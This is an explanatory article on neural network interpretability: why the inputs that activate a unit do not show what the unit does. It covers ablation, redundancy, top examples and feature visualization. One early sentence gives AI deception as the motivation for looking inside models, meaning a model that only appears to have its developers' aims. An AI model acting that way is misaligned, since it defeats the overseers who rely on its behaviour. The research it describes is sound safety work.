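# What Activates a Neural Network Unit and What the Unit Does

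## What does it mean to say what a unit does?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photo, into an output, such as a score for "dog", through many small calculations. A unit is a part of the network that outputs a number. It is usually a neuron or, in networks for images, one channel of a convolutional layer, which runs the same calculation at every position in the picture. Researchers often look for the inputs that make a unit's number high and name the unit after them, so a unit with high numbers for photos of dogs becomes a "dog neuron". The name describes what activates the unit, but readers tend to assume that it also describes what the unit does in the network, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

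### Units, weights and directions

The units of a network form layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the previous layer as its inputs. A unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. One common function, the ReLU, keeps a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative total with 0. A ReLU unit with inputs x and y outputs max(0, a·x + b·y + c), where a and b are its weights and c is its constant. The number a unit outputs for a given input is its activation.

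Take a very small network for recognising dogs. Suppose that its early layers have already boiled each photo down to two numbers: d, which is 1 if the photo shows a dog and 0 if it does not, and g, which does the same for grass. (Real networks never get numbers this clean, but the arithmetic is the same.) The next layer has three units. Unit h1 has weight 1 on d and weight 0 on g, so it detects dogs. Unit h3 has the same weights and is a second dog detector. Unit h2 has weight 0 on d and weight 1 on g, so it detects grass. The output is

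dog score = min(1, h1 + h3)

One more ReLU unit, k = max(0, 1 − h1 − h3), is enough to compute this. The score is 1 − k. The weight from h2 to k is 0, so h2 does not affect the score.

A direction is a weighted combination of the units in a layer, treated as a single unit. The sum h1 + h3 is a direction with weights 1, 0 and 1, and the dog score depends on the layer only through this sum. Researchers often study directions because a network doesn't have to represent each concept in its own unit. Many work from the hypothesis that networks represent at least some concepts as directions.

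Training, not a person, sets the weights in a real network, adjusting millions or billions of them until the outputs are right. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. They also give the practical reason for looking inside, which is that safety measures that work only on a model's behaviour can fail against deception, where a model merely appears to have the aims its developers wanted. If researchers knew what the parts did, they could watch for dangerous behaviour inside the model or change it there. Much of this work has moved from single neurons to directions, but single neurons are still worth labelling. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as the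 learned directions that researchers had built to replace them.

### Response, encoding and use

The label "dog unit" can stand for three different claims. One is that the unit responds to dogs, meaning that its activation tends to be high when the photo shows a dog. The presence of a dog is then an activation correlate of the unit, a property of inputs that goes together with its activation.

It may mean that the unit encodes dogs, so that someone who sees only the activation can tell whether the photo shows a dog. Encoding is similar to responding, but a unit can do either without the other. Unit k in the small network has activation 0 for every dog photo and 1 for every other photo, so it encodes dogs perfectly without responding to them. Another unit might respond to dogs and cars with equally high activations, in which case a high activation doesn't show which of the two is in the photo.

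Or it may mean that the network's output about dogs, such as the dog score, depends on the unit. This is a claim about the unit's causal function, its contribution to later computation and to the output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) states that one variable causes another if there is some setting of all the other variables at which changing the first changes the second.

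The same paper describes a toy network that adds three numbers. One hidden unit encodes exactly the sum of the first two numbers and another encodes exactly the third, but both have weight 0 on the output, so the network doesn't use them. The output comes entirely from a third unit, though anyone who looked only at the activations would take the other two for the two steps of the addition.

Researchers usually test for encoding with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. A good probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that later layers use it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) found that in BERT, an early language model, how well a probe could predict a property was not correlated with how much the model's task depended on that property.

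All three claims can be true of one unit. Barez and colleagues would say that a neuron corresponds to "blue" if its activation is large whenever the word "blue" occurs and near zero otherwise, and if manipulating that activation shifts the output towards or away from blue things. Only the last condition concerns what the neuron does.

Observation, or recording activations while the network runs on inputs, can show that a unit responds to something or encodes it. Intervention, or changing an activation and watching the output, can show that the output depends on the unit. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this distinction to a chatbot's refusals. If activations in a layer predict refusal, we can say that refusal is readable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the layer changes refusal, we canell say so for the conditions tested, but we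 can't yet call this the refusal mechanism.

The most basic intervention is ablation, which means replacing a unit's activation with a fixed or uninformative value to see what changes. That value is often 0 and sometimes the unit's average, and the choice can affect the result. In the dog network, 0 is a natural choice because each of the three units has activation 0 whenever its object is missing.

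### Dogs on grass

Now suppose that in the available photos every dog stands on grass, and no other photo shows any grass. Then d and g are equal for every photo, and h1, h2 and h3 are all 1 on a dog photo and all 0 on any other. A researcher who records the three units over a million of these photos gets three identical columns of figures. The photos that activate the grass detector most are photos of dogs.

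A probe has the same problem. Any three weights that add up to 1 give a weighted sum of h1, h2 and h3 that predicts "dog" without error. The weights 0, 1 and 0, for example, use h2 alone. h1 also encodes grass perfectly in these photos. Joshi and colleagues point out that in text where sentiment and topic always change together, the data cannot isolate either one.

So the researcher turns to ablation. On a dog photo, the possible ablations come out as follows.

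| Ablated units | h1 + h3 | Dog score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 1 |
| h1 | 1 | 1 |
| h2 | 2 | 1 |
| h3 | 1 | 1 |
| h1 and h2 | 1 | 1 |
| h2 and h3 | 1 | 1 |
| h1 and h3 | 0 | 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 |

Removing any one unit leaves the score unchanged, even though h1 and h3 both matter. Ablating h2 has no effect because its outgoing weight is 0. Ablating h1 has no effect because h3 alone keeps the score at its maximum. The sum falls from 2 to 1, but min(1, 2) equals min(1, 1). The score falls from 1 to 0 only when h1 and h3 are both removed. The definition from Geiger and colleagues correctly distinguishes these two units from h2. With h3 at 0, moving h1 from 0 to 1 moves the score from 0 to 1, and the same holds with h1 and h3 exchanged. Changing h2 makes no difference at any setting of h1 and h3.

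*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) used the saturating sum to show that methods that measure the effect of very small changes also fail. When both inputs are at 1, the slope of the output with respect to either is zero, so these methods find no effect from either input.

Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that an effect has several causes, each sufficient on its own. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. If you take away either rock, the bottle still breaks, but it would be odd to conclude that neither rock broke it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that interpretability researchers routinely draw this kind of conclusion when they test components one at a time. Mueller recommends testing sets of components, using more varied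 inputs, and raising activations as well as removing them. Raising activations works well here, because on a photo with neither dog nor grass, forcing h1 or h3 up to 1 produces a dog score of 1, while forcing h2 up to 1 has no effect.

More varied photos can distinguish h2 from h1 and h3. A lawn without a dog gives activations of 0, 1 and 0 and a score of 0, and a dog on a beach would separate h2 from the others just as well. But however varied the photos are, activations alone can't show whether h3 affects the score. In a second version of the network, the weight from h3 to the next layer could also be 0, so that the score is min(1, h1). The activations of h1, h2 and h3 would be the same as before on every photo, but the score would depend only on h1, and h3 would have no more effect than h2. A unit's incoming weights determine when it is active. Its effect on the output depends on its outgoing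 weights and on what the rest of the network does with the result, neither of which changes its own activations.

For the same reason, activations on the original photos and single ablations are not enough to distinguish h1, h2 and h3. The joint ablation shows that h1 and h3 matter to the score, but not how the network combines them. The results above would be the same if the network took the larger of h1 and h3 instead of adding them and capping the sum at 1. Setting both to one half would distinguish the two rules, because the larger value would be one half and the capped sum would be 1. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role, and argue that establishing a role requires interventions for which rival accounts predict different results.

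### Redundancy in real networks

A three-unit network can show that a mistake is possible, but not how common it is. In 2024 Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model where several components were active together and any one could be removed without changing the result because the others were enough. There was also reason to expect few such cases, because when several causes contribute to one effect, their contributions often add up, so removing any one of them measurably reduces the effect.

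*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) has since reported something very like h1 and h3. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, six neurons, each in a different layer, make the model continue the article "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. The researchers measured the effect of removing neurons by KL divergence, which is 0 when the model's predictions stay the same and grows as they change. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing all six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect.

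They then tried all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts, with nearly all the other neurons in those layers switched off. With all six in place, the mean divergence was 0.06. Removing any single neuron left it between 0.06 and 0.07, even though the strongest could produce most of the effect alone. Removing a certain pair raised it to 0.65, and removing a third neuron as well raised it to 2.20. The six match the dog network only loosely, because they are unequal and only partly interchangeable, but a researcher testing them one at a time in this set-up would have dismissed them all. Testing pairs takes much more computation, since one layer of this model has 14,336 such neurons, which make more than 100 million pairs.

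*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) found a related pattern in three smaller language models, using questions that take two steps to answer, such as from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz gave 12 chosen neurons the activations they had on the first step alone, which usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, Simba. The effects of the individual neurons mostly added up, consistent with Mueller's expectation. Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group worked, two subsets with no neuron in common each worked alone, so a neuron can have a measurable effect and still be replaceable.

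When many units carry the same information, ablating a direction can make more sense than ablating a single unit. In the dog network, removing the direction h1 + h3 turns activations of 1, 1 and 1 into 0, 1 and 0, and the score drops to 0. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports the same contrast in a trained language model, for a unit that separates function words such as "the" from content words. Ablating the unit changed next-word predictions by less than 0.001 nats (a measure of prediction error). Removing the direction for that distinction did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same size.

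Some units are indispensable, and ablating one of them alone is enough to show it. Shilov and colleagues also describe a group of neurons that copies names from earlier in a text. In that group, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Such a large effect is good evidence that the output depends on the unit, at least on the prompts tested, but a null result is much weaker evidence that it does not.

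## Do the inputs that excite a unit most show what it detects?

Researchers usually name a unit after what its strongest examples, the inputs that activate it most, have in common. To find these examples, they run the network on a large dataset, record the unit's activation on every input, and take the ten or so inputs with the highest activations.

In an image network, a channel has an activation at every position in the picture. Some researchers average these into one number per picture and rank the pictures, while others rank the positions. *DUNE* (2026), which tries to separate the different things a unit responds to, ranks positions, so one photo can supply several of the top examples.

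The method takes little compute, needs no list of concepts in advance, and produces real photos or sentences that people can inspect. But it finds only the strongest examples in the dataset, and other inputs may activate the unit more. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) found that, for neurons in BERT, the most activating real word produced only about 3% of the activation that an artificially optimised input could.

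### One neuron, three names

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested whether the name given to a neuron changes with the dataset. They ran BERT-base on 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. BERT's last layer turns each sentence into 768 numbers, and they treated each number as the activation of one neuron.

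On the Quora questions, neuron 221 appeared to detect song titles. Its top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On the question-answering passages, its top sentences described dated historical events, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the novels, they described people taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. The network was the same each time, but each collection on its own would have suggested a different, clear label for the neuron.

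To find out how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether each set had a pattern, meaning any property that several sentences shared. Some sets were the top ten for a randomly chosen neuron, some were the top ten for a random direction (one with weights picked by chance), and the rest were ten sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged each set. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top examples or random ones.

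| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

So the patterns in the top tens were not just imagined. They also covered nearly seven of the ten sentences on average, compared with five for the few patterns found in random sets. But the patterns changed with the collection, and the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

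A direction picked at random is unlikely to be one of BERT's own detectors. If a clear pattern in the top ten were a sign of a real detector, neurons should have shown patterns more often than random directions, but they did not. A pattern in a neuron's top ten is therefore weak evidence that the neuron is a sensible unit to study, since almost any direction would show one too. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists this among the method's known weaknesses and traces it to a 2014 paper on image networks by Christian Szegedy and colleagues.

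This doesn't prove that neurons detect nothing. A random direction may happen to point partly towards a real concept, and with 25 and 33 sets the study could have missed a modest difference. The "neurons" were also components of a layer's final output, with no function such as ReLU applied to each one separately. A unit with its own ReLU is more likely to differ from a random direction.

### Where the patterns came from

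Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed three causes. One is that each collection covers a narrow range of English. BERT's numbers for Quora questions and for sentences from novels are so far apart that a simple classifier could usually tell from them which collection a sentence came from. The sentences that activate neuron 221 most in one collection are therefore far from those that activate it most in another. We cannot always keep the pattern with the higher activations and discard the other as weaker, because the ranges of the top-ten activations overlapped in 38% of the comparisons between two collections.

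That explains why the patterns differ. The second cause, which explains why there are patterns at all, is that BERT gives similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings. The ten sentences at the far end of almost any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours with a topic in common. Similarly, the ten most north-easterly towns in a country will probably share a dialect, but "north-east" does not mean that dialect, and the top ten in another country will share a different one. To check this, the researchers compared the distances among the top ten sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. On a scale where 1 means that the two sets of distances match exactly, neurons with a pattern scored 0.026 and neurons without one scored 0.010. Neurons with a pattern scored higher, as predicted, but both scores are low, so neighbouring sentences are probably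 not the whole explanation.

The third cause is the annotators. One of the six found 1.6 patterns per set, while another found 0.56.

A few unusual sentences also appeared in the top ten for many neurons. One question about a lyric featuring Snoop Dogg was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of the Quora sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places. The changing patterns persisted after the researchers removed these sentences, so outliers were not the main cause.

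The study did find signs of concepts that hold across collections. The researchers sorted each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often common words occurred in each group. Within a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the five groups for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce in all four at once, so some neurons do track something general, though the ten inputs that excite them most are a poor place to look for it.

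### What the top ten leaves out

A second problem is that the top ten inputs show only the extreme end of a unit's activity, and more datasets would not fix this. Suppose a researcher runs a network on 100,000 inputs. Ten inputs of type A give the unit an activation of 10, 1,000 inputs of type B give it 5, and the rest give it 0. The top ten are all type A, so the researcher names the unit after type A.

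Type A supplies 10 × 10 = 100 of the unit's total activation, and type B supplies 1,000 × 5 = 5,000, which is 50 times as much. Type B also makes up 99% of the inputs that activate the unit. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a weight, nearly everything the unit contributes over the dataset comes from inputs the researcher never saw.

The reverse is also possible. If the next layer uses only the part of the activation above 7, a type A input contributes 3 and a type B input contributes nothing, so the name from the top ten describes the only inputs on which the unit has an effect. We can't tell from the top ten or the totals which case applies.

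Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a channel's effect comes from the inputs that excite it most. They set the channels of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, to 0 one at a time and recorded how much this changed the classifier's accuracy and error on each of 50,000 photos. The 15 photos with the highest activations accounted for an average of 0.258% of a channel's total effect, the top 100 for 1.522%, and the top 5,000 for only 31%.

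If every photo mattered equally, 15 photos would account for 0.03% of the total, so a strong example matters about nine times as much as an ordinary one, but there are very few strong examples. The total also counts helpful and harmful changes alike, so tiny shifts on thousands of irrelevant photos may inflate it. Still, some of the weaker responses are clearly not noise. Channel 136 in a late layer responded most strongly to snow and skiing and less strongly to dog-like animals, and the ten strongest examples would have shown only the snow.

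A unit's top ten examples also leave out inputs that fit the name but don't activate the unit. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a unit that activates only for pets and a dataset of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The names "pet" and "animal" both fit all three pictures that activate the unit. Only the other three, which show animals but don't activate it, reveal that "animal" is too broad. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) makes the same criticism of studies that ask people to rate a name against a unit's top examples, which was long the usual way to check a name.

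### Units that respond to something missing

Some units activate because something is absent. In the small dog network, unit k computes max(0, 1 − h1 − h3), and all the photos without dogs tie for its highest activation. Its top ten might include three cars, a beach and two kitchens, but none would show a dog, even though the absence of dogs explains the unit's behaviour.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, studied such units in image classifiers. By their definition, a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the unit's activation. A unit will do this if it has a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept and something else keeps its activation up when the concept is missing. In unit k, the constant 1 keeps the activation up. Another concept can do this instead, in which case the unit responds when that concept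 is present and the first is missing.

They built a small network of the second kind, modelled on the motion detectors of flies. One of its outputs is the amount of left-to-right motion minus the amount of right-to-left motion. The example that activates this output most shows left-to-right motion, which is only half of the rule. The example with the lowest activation shows right-to-left motion, which reveals the subtraction. For a ReLU unit, researchers have to rank inputs by the total before the ReLU is applied, because the ReLU hides the difference between inputs that suppress the unit and inputs that are irrelevant to it.

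The researchers then looked for the same thing in three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. For each unit in a late layer, they took the 100 photos that activated it most and pasted a small square into a corner of each. The square came from a random image, from one of the inputs that activated the unit most, or from one that activated it least. The table gives the average activation afterwards.

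| Classifier | Nothing pasted | Random square | Most activating square | Least activating square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

Pasting any square into a photo disturbs it a little, so the random squares serve as a control. They reduced the VGG19 units' activation by about a tenth on average, while the least activating squares reduced it by more than two thirds, even though whatever had excited the unit was usually still in the picture. The effect is similar in ResNet-50 and weaker in ViT-B/16. Units that respond to absence are therefore not limited to hand-built networks, although these averages don't show what in the squares suppressed the activation.

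Hesse and colleagues found that one channel that matters for recognising Border Collies responds to parts of Border Collies and is suppressed by parts of Leonbergers, another breed of dog. This makes sense for a classifier that has to separate many similar breeds, since evidence against the most similar alternative is useful. The researchers show three such cases and say they saw the pattern repeatedly, but they did not count how many channels follow it.

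Overlooking an absence can cause practical problems. In another experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on photos of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch next to it and no malignant one did. The classifier learned to rely on the patch. A standard correction, which penalises the classifier during training for treating the patch as evidence of "benign", seemed to work until the researchers put patches next to malignant lesions instead. The classifier then recognised only 17% of the malignant lesions, because it was still treating a missing patch as evidence of "malignant". Penalising that as well raised the figure to 43%, but the classifier still missed most of the malignant lesions.

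### Turning a name into a test

People usually defend strongest examples as a source of hypotheses rather than proof, which seems right. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared descriptions written from a neuron's top examples with descriptions written from random ones, by using each description to predict the neuron's activations. For neurons that respond to text, the descriptions from top examples scored 0.240 and those from random examples scored 0.149. The comparison somewhat favoured the top examples, because the inputs used for scoring were also top examples. Still, ten random inputs would often not activate the neuron at all, leaving a researcher no evidence from which to form a hypothesis.

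A hypothesis still needs a test that it could fail. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended repeating the exercise on several datasets, but van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) have since shown, in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, that the results are harder to interpret than they may appear. They studied learned features, which are directions that a second network finds in a layer. One language model described each feature from its top ten examples, and another scored the description by how well it predicted where the feature was active. They used four collections of text: two of general web pages, one of Wikipedia articles and one of computer code.

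If a score reflects the feature, it should stay roughly the same when the text changes. The researchers measured this with a reliability coefficient that is 1 when all the variation in scores comes from stable differences between features and about 0 when none of it does. Across four scoring methods and two language models, the coefficient was between 0.02 and 0.41, and the researchers consider anything under 0.5 poor. Some features may be specific to code or to encyclopedias, but that would not explain why scores were also unstable between the two collections of web pages. When the researchers drew a different ten of the top 100 examples from a single collection, the coefficient was no better, between −0.08 and 0.35.

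So if a name works on one dataset and fails on another, the cause may be the dataset or chance in which ten examples were drawn. Drawing several sets of examples from each dataset would help separate the two. The study measured scores and did not test whether people would have given the features new names. The descriptions stayed similar by automatic measures, so this is not a repeat of the BERT result.

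Another remedy is to sample from the whole range of activations. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found that descriptions based only on top examples were concise and specific but missed much of what activated a feature. Descriptions based on random samples of its active inputs covered more of them but sometimes described the strongest ones less well. Taking equal numbers from each tenth of the range could produce descriptions too broad to be useful.

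The example with types A and B shows that any single way of sampling can miss a type. Ten inputs drawn at random from the 1,010 that activate the unit would include no type A about 90% of the time. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a method called MaxAct*, which picks 15 inputs at random from the top 1,000 and would usually miss type A too. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quarter of the active range. That sample would include all ten inputs of type A and about twenty of type B, so a reader could notice that there are two types.

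The most direct test of a unit's name is to make new inputs that would show if the name is wrong. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, do this with an image generator. They derive candidate names from the 20 photos that excite a neuron most, generate new pictures of each candidate, and count how many push the neuron above a level that only 1% of ordinary photos reach. For one neuron in a small classifier, the top photos suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The new pictures separated the two names, since only 26% of the beard pictures passed that level, compared with 98% of the curly coat pictures.

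In ResNet-50, names from six earlier methods passed this test between 45% and 58% of the time. Names from the new method passed 86% of the time, though it discards the names that do badly before averaging. Without that step, they passed 73% of the time. The test also depends on how well the generator can produce the relevant images. For a classifier trained on satellite images, the pass rate fell to 75%, and the generated images did not look much like real ones.

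Generating pictures of curly coats shows that curly coats are enough to excite the neuron, but it can't show that nothing else is. To test that, a researcher can take a photo that already excites a unit and remove only the thing the unit is named after. *LINE* (2026) reports that removing a volcano from one photo and a steam train from another brought the activations of the units with those names close to zero. In the example of a dog on grass, removing the dog and leaving the lawn makes h1 fall to 0 while h2 stays at 1. The test is imperfect because the editor has to fill the hole with something, and as Hesse and colleagues point out, the filling may also affect the unit.

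Ji and colleagues call their procedure a verification of a neuron's function, but the pass rate measures only what activates the neuron. They also ablated neuron 39 of ResNet-50, which responds mainly to the eyes of cats. The classifier's accuracy then fell mostly on species of cat, which is evidence about what the neuron does.

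## Do images made to excite a unit show how it works?

Instead of searching a dataset for inputs that excite a unit, feature visualization uses optimisation to synthesise an image that excites it as strongly as possible. In principle this could solve the problem of dogs on grass, because an optimised image needs to contain only what raises the activation, whereas a photo shows whatever was in front of the camera. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argued in *Feature Visualization*, the article that popularised the method, that optimisation "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes".

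### Climbing from noise

The procedure starts with an image of random noise. A computer calculates the gradient of the unit's activation, which is a list of how much a small change in each pixel would raise or lower it. It then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this many times. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the step as

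x ← x + η · ∂f(x)/∂x

where x is the image, f(x) is the activation and η sets the size of the step. The climb ends at a local maximum, which is higher than everything near it but may not be the highest point there is.

In the small dog network, we can treat d and g as the input. While h1 is active, its gradient is 1 for d and 0 for g. If both start at 0.1 and η is 0.1, nine steps raise d to 1 and leave g at 0.1. The result is a dog with almost no lawn, even if every dog in the available photos stood on grass. The same procedure for h2 produces a lawn with almost no dog, so the procedure lets us distinguish two units that we could not tell apart using those photos.

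Like recorded activations, though, the image made to excite h3 is the same whether h3's outgoing weight is 1 or 0, so it can't show whether h3 affects the dog score.

Nothing stops the climb at d = 1, either. After 50 steps d is 5.1, although it never exceeds 1 in a photo. The input is now off-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the inputs the network normally receives. Real pixels have a maximum brightness, but the search can still go off-distribution because it covers all possible images, and photos are a tiny fraction of those. For example, if the target is a channel's average over all positions, an image that repeats one pattern everywhere can score higher than any photo that shows it once.

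Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) report in *Don't trust your eyes* that visualizations usually activate units much more than photos do. They also trained a small classifier to tell photos from finished and unfinished visualizations, and it classified 99.49% of new images correctly. The gap in activation is smaller in networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to mislead a network. For some units in one such network, a photo produced slightly more activation than the visualization did.

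### Keeping the image natural

Following the gradient alone usually produces an image full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns that still excite the unit strongly. Olah and colleagues compare these patterns to adversarial examples. They suspect the patterns arise partly because convolutional networks shrink an image between layers, which creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

Researchers therefore add regularisation, which pushes the image towards looking natural. One common form, used in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), is to maximise

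L(x) − λ · R(x)

where L(x) is the activation, R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. If R(x) measures the differences between neighbouring pixels, the image comes out smoother, but it also loses some real edges.

Another approach is to shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes keep growing. Olah and colleagues used 2,560 steps, rotating the image by up to 5 degrees and changing its size by up to 5%. They also optimised the image as a sum of waves instead of as separate pixels, which kept fine patterns from growing fastest. A third approach is to search only among images that a generative model can produce. This gives the most realistic results, but makes it hard to know which parts of the image come from the unit and which from the generator.

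Strong regularisation can bring back the problem that optimisation was meant to solve. If a generator has learned that dogs stand on grass, it may add a lawn to the image for h1. Weak regularisation makes the lawn less likely, but the image may then excite the unit through patterns that never occur in photos.

### Do photos and visualizations take the same path?

Geirhos and colleagues reasoned that a visualization can explain how a network processes photos only if the network processes the visualization in a similar way. They tested this on Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet), an older image classifier that Olah and colleagues had used. They chose units in the last layer because each stands for a known class, such as a breed of dog or a type of aircraft.

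They made ten visualizations for each of ten random classes and recorded the activations in every layer. They compared these with the activations for photos using a rank correlation, which measures how closely two sets of activations match in their order from lowest to highest. They rescaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between two photos of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photos of different classes.

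In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity between a class's visualizations and its photos was close to 0. In those layers, photos of cats were no more similar to visualizations of cats than to photos of pizzas. The similarity rose only in the last third of the network. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

To test whether any unusual image would fail this check, the researchers repeated it with two other sets of photos, one of which showed only objects that the classifier had no class for. Except in the last few layers, photos of the same kind of object were still processed much more alike than visualizations and photos were. An ordinary change of dataset is therefore not enough to explain the result.

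Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. This conclusion is somewhat stronger than their evidence, which comes from one network, one visualization method and only units in the last layer. The correlation also covers every activation in a layer, more than 800,000 in the largest, so a visualization could match photos on the few activations that matter for a class and differ on the rest. But the mismatch extends into layers that Olah and colleagues had described as detecting parts of objects, and a good picture of a cat should share those parts with photos of cats.

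Passing the check wouldn't prove much either. The researchers give the example of a unit that detects grass in a dataset where all cows stand on grass. A realistic visualization of a cow on grass would pass, even though the unit doesn't detect cows. They also showed that someone can build a network whose visualizations are unrelated to its normal behaviour, so an outside auditor can't rely on them.

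### What the highest and lowest points leave open

Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for most kinds of function, knowing the inputs that give a unit its highest and lowest activations does not guarantee that we can predict how it responds to other inputs. This is true even when the optimisation used to find those inputs works perfectly.

Take two functions of a single number x between 0 and 1:

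f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)

f₂(x) = min(1, 2x)

Both functions have a minimum of 0, reached at x = 0, and a maximum of 1, reached at x = 1. But at x = ½, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1. Someone who knows only the two extremes can do no better than guess ½, which is off by ½ in either case. Both functions are ordinary. f₁ is a single ReLU unit, and f₂ is the capped sum from the dog network with h1 and h3 both equal to x.

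The theorem generalises this example. Guessing halfway between the minimum and the maximum is never wrong by more than half the distance between them. No other prediction rule can guarantee a smaller error, because for any function the theorem covers, there is another of the same kind, with the same extremes in the same places, on which the rule's largest error is at least half that distance. A second theorem shows that no rule can reliably tell even whether an activation is nearer to the maximum or the minimum. The table gives the results for several kinds of function.

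| Kind of function | Can the extremes predict other activations closely? | Can they predict which extreme an activation is nearer to? |
|---|---|---|
| Any neural network | No | No |
| Only rising or only falling | No | No |
| Convex (never bending downwards) | No | No |
| Slope below a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| Weighted sum of several inputs, plus a constant | No | No |
| Straight line in one input | Yes | Yes |
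| Constant | Yes | Yes |

It may seem surprising that weighted sums fail. Consider two units that read d and g:

u = 0.9 · d + 0.1 · (1 − g)

v = 0.1 · d + 0.9 · (1 − g)

Units u and v both reach their maximum of 1 for a dog without grass and their minimum of 0 for grass without a dog, so a perfect visualization would be the same for both. But u mainly detects dogs and v mainly detects the absence of grass, so for a dog on grass u is 0.9 and v is 0.1.

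These worst-case results rule out a guarantee, but they don't show that visualizations usually mislead. The theorems also apply to the dataset examples that activate a unit most strongly. The researchers leave open whether ordinary training tends to produce units that are easy to predict, but they found a hint that simpler units are easier to understand. Among 84 units of Inception-V1, people did better on those whose gradient changed direction less in the first steps of the optimization (a correlation of −0.36). How straight the whole optimization path was did not correlate with how well people did.

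### Can people predict activations from these images?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether visualizations help people predict what activates a unit. People saw reference images for a channel of Inception-V1 and chose which of two new photos activated it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with visualizations as references and 92% with real photos, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also faster and more confident with real photos. In a second experiment, people who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't.

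This task was about as easy as the researchers could make it, because one photo came from the top of the channel's activation range and the other from the bottom. It also didn't test the main argument for optimisation, which is that optimisation isolates what causes a unit to activate. A person might choose the right photo because it shows a lawn, even if the lawn has no effect on the unit.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task to test that argument. They took a photo that strongly activated a unit and made two versions of it, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different part. In one version the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other it was where it reduced the activation least. People saw both versions and had to choose the one that still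 activated the unit more. To do this well, they needed to know which part of the photo mattered.

Each of the 250 or so crowdworkers in the main comparison saw one type of reference image, or none. They were right 68% of the time with visualizations (the results section reports 67%), 66% to 67% with alternatives such as photos from the dataset, and 60% with no reference images. Visualizations helped a little, but no more than photos did. Two of the researchers took the test and scored 69% with visualizations and 73% with photos. Someone who always chose the version in which the main object was less covered would have scored 63%.

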